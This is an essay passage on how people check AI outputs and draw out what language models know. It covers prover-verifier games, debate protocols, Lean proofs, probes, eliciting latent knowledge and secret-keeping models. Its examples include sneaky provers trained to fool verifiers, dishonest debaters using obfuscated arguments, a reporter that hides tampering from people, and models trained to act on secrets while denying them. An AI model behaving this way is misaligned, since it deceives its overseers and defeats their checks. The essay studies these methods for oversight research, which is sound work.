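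Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and it solved more problems. It still solved fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. An early solution might contain several obvious errors, while a late one might contain only a single sentence wrongly turned into an equation. People caught fewer of the late mistakes, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

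Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. To test the verifiers further, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them, using three different rewards. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood all three kinds of sneaky prover for 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation until the fifth round.

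Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same family of models. This resembles a cryptographic argument, but the evidence for soundness is weaker. It consists of a few attacks that failed within a fixed budget, whereas cryptographic arguments can rely on problems such as computing discrete logarithms, which many people have tried to solve efficiently for decades.

The helpful prover and the sneaky prover are also the same network with different prompts. If the verifier accepts a solution, that is some evidence that the solution is right, but it would be odd to conclude that the network is honest. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a legible solution lets the reader check the result while ignoring how the model reached it.

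Their verifier reads one message and decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier ask questions and treats the conversation as a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then chooses its best response. If the players' scores depend on the worst case over all questions, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. The experiments trained the networks on average performance, with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, so the theorem does not cover the trained networks.

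In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes were the same apart from the names of the nodes. Hammond and Adam-Day made the verifier's network too simple to do this reliably alone, but it learned to judge almost perfectly when it could question a stronger prover. An easy strategy is to pick a node in one graph and see whether the prover can name a matching node in the other. The verifier cannot use this strategy in the one-message protocol, where it cannot ask questions, and that protocol brought no improvement. Debate between two provers did not help either.

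The second experiment was closer to practical use. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to judge whether a Python program met its specification, with the larger GPT-4o as prover. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, questioning one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gap arose because the lone verifier had learned to be too reluctant to accept programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels during training, its average accuracy rose considerably. They warn that their methods, though inspired by theory, do not guarantee safety.

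### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions too hard for a human to judge directly. One AI system answers the question and splits its argument into smaller claims. A second system picks a claim to dispute, the first splits that claim again, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a human to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The dispute might narrow to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is in use, which the human can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

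The 2018 paper proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. But when the debaters have limited computing power, an honest one can lose even when it knows that its opponent is wrong.

Let N be a 500-digit product of two 250-digit primes, and suppose a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor of N. The honest debater can quickly find out that N is composite by running a primality test, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. To win, it has to pick the false claim, but the test doesn't show which one that is.

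With N = 91 and the ranges 2–4, 5–7 and 8–9, the flaw is in the middle range, but you can see this only because you can factor 91. For the 500-digit number, narrowing the first ten ranges to a single candidate divisor takes about 250 rounds. If the honest debater picks ranges at random, it reaches the right candidate with probability about $10^{-250}$. Otherwise, the human does one division, finds that the candidate does not divide N, and declares the dishonest debater the winner.

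This is an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater does not know the factors either and doesn't need them. The honest debater, like the person who received Tompa's number, is certain that a divisor exists but cannot produce one. A human could run the primality test too, so nobody would hold this particular debate, but it illustrates cases in which the debaters have good evidence but the human cannot assess it. Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had come up naturally in experiments.

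In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a constant number of human judgements is enough to check any polynomial-time computation. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. This stops the dishonest debater in the example, who could never write out $10^{250}$ divisions, but it also removes the main advantage of debate, that most of the argument can stay unwritten.

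### Betting on where the flaw is

In the 2025 protocol, the prover still splits the question into subclaims, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, the opponent acts as an estimator and states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

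In the example, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no divisor, while also holding that exactly one range contains a divisor. This is consistent with its belief that N is composite. The dishonest prover does not know where the divisor is, so it can only pick a range at random and bet that 90% is too low. If someone could check the range immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero, so the estimator avoids defeat without locating the divisor.

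The same tactic can hurt an honest prover. Suppose N is prime and the estimator gives the same ten estimates. Each is wrong by only 10 percentage points, but together they imply that N is certainly composite. The prover can win only a small bet on any one range, even though the estimator's conclusion is completely wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The ten ranges have ρ = 10. A more robust example is the conclusion that most of twelve studies found that a drug works, when eight of them did. Overturning two of the eight would leave no majority. Suppose an estimator rejects two of the eight at random. Its probability for each of the eight is off by 1/4, but its output is always that there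 is no majority, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion had required all twelve studies to find that the drug works, ρ would be 12.

Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim. The theorem has two parts. If the prover answers honestly, its expected reward on nearly every question is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

whatever the estimator does. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

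$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is an error that a larger estimator can make smaller. If η is negligible, a prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most 80% of the honest reward, so training should favour honesty.

Both parts assume that the human judges the final small claims correctly, and that correct answers, whether yes or no, have proofs that break down into such claims. Only the first part also assumes that, for nearly all questions, the prover's argument is ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subclaim in it. If the only efficient argument for a true statement is too unstable, the prover will lose with it, so the protocol can reject true statements, though it should not reward false ones.

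The estimator's size is also a practical obstacle. It grows with $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims per split, and this factor alone is about a billion for ten subclaims. Another obstacle is that the proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers at every step. This shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way. A small ρ also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims and five splits, an opponent choosing at random would find a single flaw in one debate out of 100,000, while for ρ = 4 roughly a thousand debates give a useful signal.

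Winning a debate is weaker evidence than an accepted proof about 84 and 36, because the debate guarantee covers average rewards and an individual wrong answer can still win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a system that can answer every subclaim in some sense "knows" the answer. Their theorem assumes the honest prover can do this and gives the judge no separate way to test it.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and three new co-authors found that this did not work. The paper is theoretical and ends with advice for experiments, such as updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

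Earlier experiments with other forms of debate gave mixed results. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that language models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but little more accurately than when they judged alone. Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debaters, which made judges more accurate in debates but not with single advisers.

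### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a verifier can work without judges and estimates. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a statement and its proof so precisely that a computer checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

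International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when OpenAI released the papers.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Without a Lean version, readers have to rely on experts to find such errors, which can take months for a long proof.

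If Lean accepts a proof and its checking program works correctly, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. This is true whether the proof comes from a mathematician, a language model or someone who copied the file, so the reader does not have to trust OpenAI or know anything about the model.

The formal statement must still match what its author meant. For example, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 can be correctly stated as the claim that for every n there is a prime p, larger than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets the words "larger than n", then p = 3 works for every n, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. That proof is valid, but the conjecture remains open. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, but can skip the proof, which is usually much longer. Lean also does not check whether a result is new or important.

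A formal proof is a witness for its statement, so publishing one shows that the publisher has the witness, but once the proof is online, everyone else has it too. Showing that a particular model found the proof requires other evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. However, OpenAI did not publish the prompts. It also selected the manuscripts it judged significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give the model's success rate.

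Outsiders could learn more by giving the model new problems or asking it to prove a lemma another way, much as an extractor resets a prover and changes the question. They cannot do this because OpenAI has not released the model. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about releasing the manuscripts did not endorse the results. The group had recommended publishing formal proofs where possible and asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

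## Testing whether a language model knows a fact (2021–2026)

Outsiders cannot question the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts, but other developers publish the parameters, or weights, of their language models. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy the model, restart it and question it as often as they like. A knowledge extractor needs this control, so a language model with published weights seems an ideal prover for the definitions of 1987 and 1992. Applying those definitions is difficult mostly because of the facts that people want to ask about.

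### An extractor that cannot check its answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights stay the same during a conversation, so you can rewind the model by deleting the end of the text and continuing differently. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that every new conversation starts from the same state. Researchers can also read and alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before the probabilities. The interrogator of 1987 had similar access to a prover's tapes.

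If the claim is that a model knows the factors of a 500-digit N, the definitions apply unchanged, because anyone can check the model's answer with one division. Most facts have no witness that can be checked this way. If you ask which company built the Volvo B58, a bus, and the model answers "BMW", you cannot tell from the answer alone that it is wrong. An extractor therefore cannot check its own output, and scoring it requires an answer key.

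With an answer key, one can measure an extractor over many facts. Fix an extractor E, then pick questions x at random, and let a(x) be the right answer. Let P be the model and $P_0$ a comparison model that should not have the facts. A natural adaptation of the 1992 definition looks at the difference

$$\Pr_x\big[E^{P}(x)=a(x)\big]-\Pr_x\big[E^{P_0}(x)=a(x)\big].$$

The second term replaces the knowledge error. It covers lucky guesses and anything that E contributes by itself. Even if the difference is large, E's success on facts for which nobody has the answer is still an extrapolation.

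### What guessing costs

Take a quiz with four options per question and the right option in a random place. A guesser gets all of twenty questions right with probability

$$4^{-20}\approx 9\times 10^{-13},$$

or about once in a trillion attempts. A model that gets all twenty right is almost certainly not guessing. It may still be wrong about some other fact from the same field, since a model that is right 95% of the time passes such a quiz in 36% of attempts. For a single yes-or-no fact the guesser succeeds half the time, and asking again doesn't help, because the model can repeat its guess.

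Weaker results are more common. The bound on extraction effort divides by p − κ, where p is the prover's chance of success and κ is the knowledge error. By analogy, a model with a pass rate of 0.35 and a guessing rate of 0.25 would take 1/0.10, or ten, units of extraction effort, and a model with a pass rate of 0.26 would take a hundred. This is only an analogy, because the bound concerns the prover's chance of success on one statement, while the quiz averages over many. A model that knows some answers and guesses the rest would score 0.35 if it knew about 13% of the answers, and 0.26 if it knew about 1.3%.

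The number of questions needed is probably higher. Schnorr's extractor can check each exponent it computes, so it needs to succeed only once. Without a check, you have to distinguish a small advantage from noise, and the number of questions grows with the square of 1/(p − κ). Putting the pass rate two standard errors above guessing takes about 75 questions if the rate is 0.35 and about 7,500 if it is 0.26.

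Open questions make guessing harder and, unlike the quiz, do not list the answer among options. A model may pick "Volvo Buses" from a list but never produce the name unaided.

### Which system is the prover

Suppose a model cannot say when a museum opened, but gives the right date once someone connects it to a search engine. Both results are correct, because the prover is the weights alone in the first case and the weights together with the search engine in the second. In cryptography, the private input belongs to the prover by definition, but whoever tests a language model must specify whether the prompt, the search results and any tools count as part of the prover.

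A test of what a product could reveal to its users should include everything the product can reach. A test of whether training put a fact into the weights should exclude tools, and the tester should write the prompts before choosing the facts. Otherwise a prompt such as "Didn't the museum open in 1887?" may supply the date it is meant to elicit.

### When the probe has learned the answer itself

Many researchers train a probe instead of questioning the model. A probe is a small program that predicts some property from a model's activations. It can predict correctly even when the model doesn't know the fact being tested. Suppose the activations contain the digits of N after a model has read it. Those digits determine the factors, so a probe with enough computing power could output the factors even if the model knows nothing about them. Cryptographers prevent this by limiting the extractor's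 running time. A time limit is not enough for a probe, because it can also learn from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe learns on its own. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always get tag 12. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

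| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored about the same on the real tags. The control shows that the second probe could memorise almost any list of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking this probe to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

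Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Activations that make it easy to tell which word the model is reading also make memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives this as the reason one probe looked like the least selective of those compared, scoring 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had already found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but 5.4 points lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes the identity of each word more accessible.

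Researchers still use such controls and design them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

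A selective probe shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the property and is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, slightly overstates what this shows when it says high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

### What philosophers would add

Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for saying that a model has a belief. The use criterion requires the model to rely partly on an internal mark that distinguishes true sentences from false ones when it chooses its output. A probe needs this extra criterion because, unlike Bellare and Goldreich's extractor, it can read information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for use by altering the model's activations and checking whether its output changes.

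Most philosophical accounts of knowledge require more than a correct answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turned five of them into tests for language models. In its example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict account, which requires a belief to be consistent with everything else the model believes. It does know this under an account that requires only a true belief with a justification, because its step-by-step explanation was sound. An extractor that checked only the first answer would also count the model as knowing the fact.

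Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models currently know nothing and 11% said that they know something. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they know nothing and 34% said that they know something. Both groups favoured a definition of knowledge that requires a belief to come from intellectual virtue, which means roughly that the belief aims at the truth and reaches it for that reason. Of the philosophers, 84% rejected the idea that knowing a fact is just having it stored where it can be retrieved. The cryptographers' definition is closest to this idea, though it also requires the fact to be true. I don't think this counts against using it to test a model, but a report that a model "knows" something should name the test.

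### A reporter that nobody can correct

Needing an answer key becomes a serious problem when a model may have information that people lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond and whose machinery is operated by an AI system. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if a given plan were carried out, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look good.

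To predict that video, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using the predictor's internal computations. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

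- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it in human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point where the diamond is and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

When people can see what is happening, the translator and the simulator give the same answers. When a plan fools the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that all is well. Training adjusts the reporter only according to its answers in the simple cases, so the training score does not favour the translator. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the score favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

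The human simulator's score is therefore a baseline that matters, as well as the score from guessing. On a quiz of questions that people answer correctly, the human simulator scores 100%. If κ is the score that a reporter can reach without passing on what the predictor has computed, then κ is 1 on this quiz, and even a perfect score leaves p − κ at zero. To tell the two reporters apart, you need questions that would fool the human judges but whose answers someone has obtained in another way, for example by staging thefts. Even then, the reporter may behave differently in cases too elaborate to stage.

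*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model by telling it how well informed its evaluator is, across a range of levels, and later asks it to answer for an ideal evaluator. The method depends on the learned pattern continuing beyond the best-informed evaluator used in training, so it also relies on generalizing from simple cases to hard ones.

### Consistency in place of an answer key

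In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human answers. They looked for something in the model's activations that behaves like truth, in that it holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The model reads it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe turns each set of activations into a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to make the following sum small, averaged over many questions:

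$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the second term penalises it. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the two terms sum to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from the "No" activations, so that the probe does not just detect which word came last.

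They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Across five of the models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. The sixth was left out of these averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. A probe trained with an answer key reached 83.7%. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead the models into answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe reading its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations evidently still separated right answers from wrong ones when its output had become less reliable.

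A probe trained this way may separate true statements from false ones but leave unclear which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which uses only one bit of information from the answer key, and they sketched a way to avoid using it.

The larger problem is that many properties besides truth give consistent pairs of answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the objective perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the objective are 0. For example, a probe that answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters gets the best possible score.

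A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the desired pattern, subtracting each of its two probabilities from 1 makes it agree. The new probe gets the same score as the original, once the formula is slightly corrected to treat yes and no alike.

The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training finds them. A simple linear probe may be unable to count letters from the activations. Which feature a probe finds depends on which one stands out most, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally. Using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probes' accuracy at judging the review dropped to 50%, and a substantial number of them learned to detect which word had been added with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt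 introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion. When the prompt described only her general views, nearly half of the probes still learned them in the cases those views covered.

A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small human simulator. It satisfies every consistency condition, because people's beliefs about a film are as consistent as the truth about it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge either. So when this method succeeds, it shows that the activations contain some consistent distinction, but identifying that distinction requires an answer key. When it fails, the reason may only be that another distinction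 was more prominent.

Probes trained with an answer key have an easier task than probes trained without one. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Mallen and Belrose showed in 2024 that linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations of "quirky" language models even when the models' output was wrong.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models encode more facts than they express. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who manufactured a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters answered each question 1,000 times. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if it had not come up.

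They define knowledge of a fact by ranking. Given some way of scoring answers, they form every pair of a right and a wrong answer and count how often the right one scores higher. External scores use only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, either to the answer itself or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe. They trained it on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so it could not learn the tested facts from its training examples. Their example with Gemma 2 9B shows the difference for the question of who produced the Volvo B58:

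| Answer | Correct | Probability of giving it | Score for "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

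BMW makes an engine called the B58, which explains the usual answer. The probe ranks both correct answers highest, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. But the probe's outputs are meant as probabilities, and even the top answer, "Volvo Buses", scores below one half. Judging each answer separately, with one half as the cutoff, would therefore have rejected all six.

Over all questions, the probe's ranking score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first although the model had never given it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no paraphrase of the answer came up and that the model assigned the answer a probability below 1%.

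This is good evidence that activations hold information that the model's answers do not show. It is less clear whether this amounts to knowledge in the cryptographers' sense, because someone had to put the true answer on the list. The probe recognises an answer but doesn't produce one, just as the associate who copied N can recognise a factor but not find one. An extractor could not try every candidate factor of a 500-digit number, but it could run the probe on a list of every vehicle manufacturer, so nobody would have to supply the true answer. Gekhman and colleagues note that the list for whom someone married would have about 8.2 billion names. A longer list also gives the probe more chances to rank a wrong name first, so a test should measure how often it does this with wrong answers that, like the true one, the model never gives.

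The practical gain without such a list was modest. Taking the model's most likely token at each step gave the right answer to 21.2% of questions. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the true answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%.

A successful probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is absent, since there are countless other ways to read them. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap between the probe and three external scores, and a better way of asking the model could shrink that gap. For Llama, asking whether an answer was true had already closed much of it.

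### Models trained to keep a secret

A test for hidden knowledge is easier to judge if the researchers have hidden the knowledge themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to act on a secret and deny having it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word itself does not appear in the training data.
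- The second follows an instruction hidden in its prompt in Base64, a simple code for writing data as letters and digits, and refuses to decode it on request.
- The third answers as if the user is a woman, or in another version a man, but says that it cannot tell.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned the secrets. The third kind of model, for example, had to answer 400 two-option questions, such as which daily dose of iron suits the user. All three kinds did far better than the original models and about as well as an original model that had the secret in its prompt. This evidence of knowledge comes from the models' use of the secrets, so it doesn't depend on any extractor.

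A smaller model, the auditor, then had to name the secret. In the most successful method, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. An extractor can write part of the prover's reply in this way, unlike a verifier in an ordinary conversation. In another method, the researchers had the model write the user's next message, on the theory that the training in secrecy applied mainly to the model's own role. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender.

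A model without a secret would also complete the sentence, and for gender it would be right half the time. An auditor that always answers "female" would be right about every model of the female version. Cywiński and colleagues averaged over female and male versions, so no fixed answer could be right more than 50% of the time. For the coded instruction, they chose an auditor that could not decode Base64, because otherwise it could have learned the secret by decoding the prompt itself. In this case the model has the secret only together with its prompt, since the weights hold only the ability to decode.

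Methods that read the activations helped less. One treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they make most likely. Another breaks activations down into features that people can label. On ordinary questions, such as requests for a hint, information from these methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original model, which serves as $P_0$, did not help, except slightly with Base64, which that model could already partly decode.

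On direct questions about the secret these methods often found nothing, and with the secret word almost every method failed. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without calling on the secret, so the activations need not contain it at that moment. The model still has the secret, as its hints show. A null result from activations therefore applies only to the text the model was processing. (A deliberately obfuscated prover might resist even a search of everything it contains.)

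Training data can also make a secret word unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, the training data for two of the models consisted almost entirely of conversations related to the secret, which biased the activations towards the secret whatever the topic. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation removed the effect. Secrets that arise during a commercial model's long training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to find.

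### Training as a way to extract

When a model fails to give an answer, a little further training may get it to state what it already knows, but the training may also teach it the answer. If you train a model on the sentence "The Volvo B58 was built by Volvo Buses" and it then answers correctly, you cannot tell whether it knew the fact before.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) sorts facts before training by how often the model already gets them right. The experiment asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogues, randomly sampling 50 answers for each term. A fact counts as latent if at least one answer is right, and the experiment also separates facts with more than 10% right answers from the rest. If the latent facts respond differently to training on the same material, that would suggest the weights already held some information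 about them.

Whether one success in 50 is too low a bar depends on the number of possible answers. If a catalogue has 20,000 identifiers, 50 random guesses include the right one for about one term in 400. With yes-or-no questions, 50 random guesses practically always include the right answer, so every such fact would count as known.

Other methods train on some facts and test on different ones, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their probe. *Split Personality Training* gives a model a second persona to reveal what the first one knows. This persona is supposed to have direct access to the model's internal states, which an outside program would have to interpret. Success on facts that did not appear in the training would be evidence that the model knew them. A failure could also mean that the persona had too little training, but more training raises the risk of teaching it the facts.

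*MechELK* (2026), a preprint, describes a method that does not change the model's weights. It locates promising features in the activations, alters them to check that they affect the output, and then amplifies them. It reports identifying latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for facts the model never had. If a question has two possible answers and the visible one is wrong, always choosing the other would score 100%, whether or not the model knew the fact.

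### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures each activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

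This method comes closer than a probe to Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use because it starts from causes, while a probe finds whatever correlates with a label. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space of its model Claude, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also reports that J-space patterns affect how well Claude performs tasks that require such flexible use.

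This is evidence of what a model is able to report and reason with at that moment. It isn't evidence of truth, because "France" can be just as active when the model is about to give a wrong answer to a question about Spain. It also doesn't show by itself that the model knows a particular fact about France. Testing that still requires questions and an answer key.

A null result needs careful interpretation, because a simple fact may be missing from the J-space of a model that states it correctly every time. Anthropic found that the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. When the researchers kept Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.
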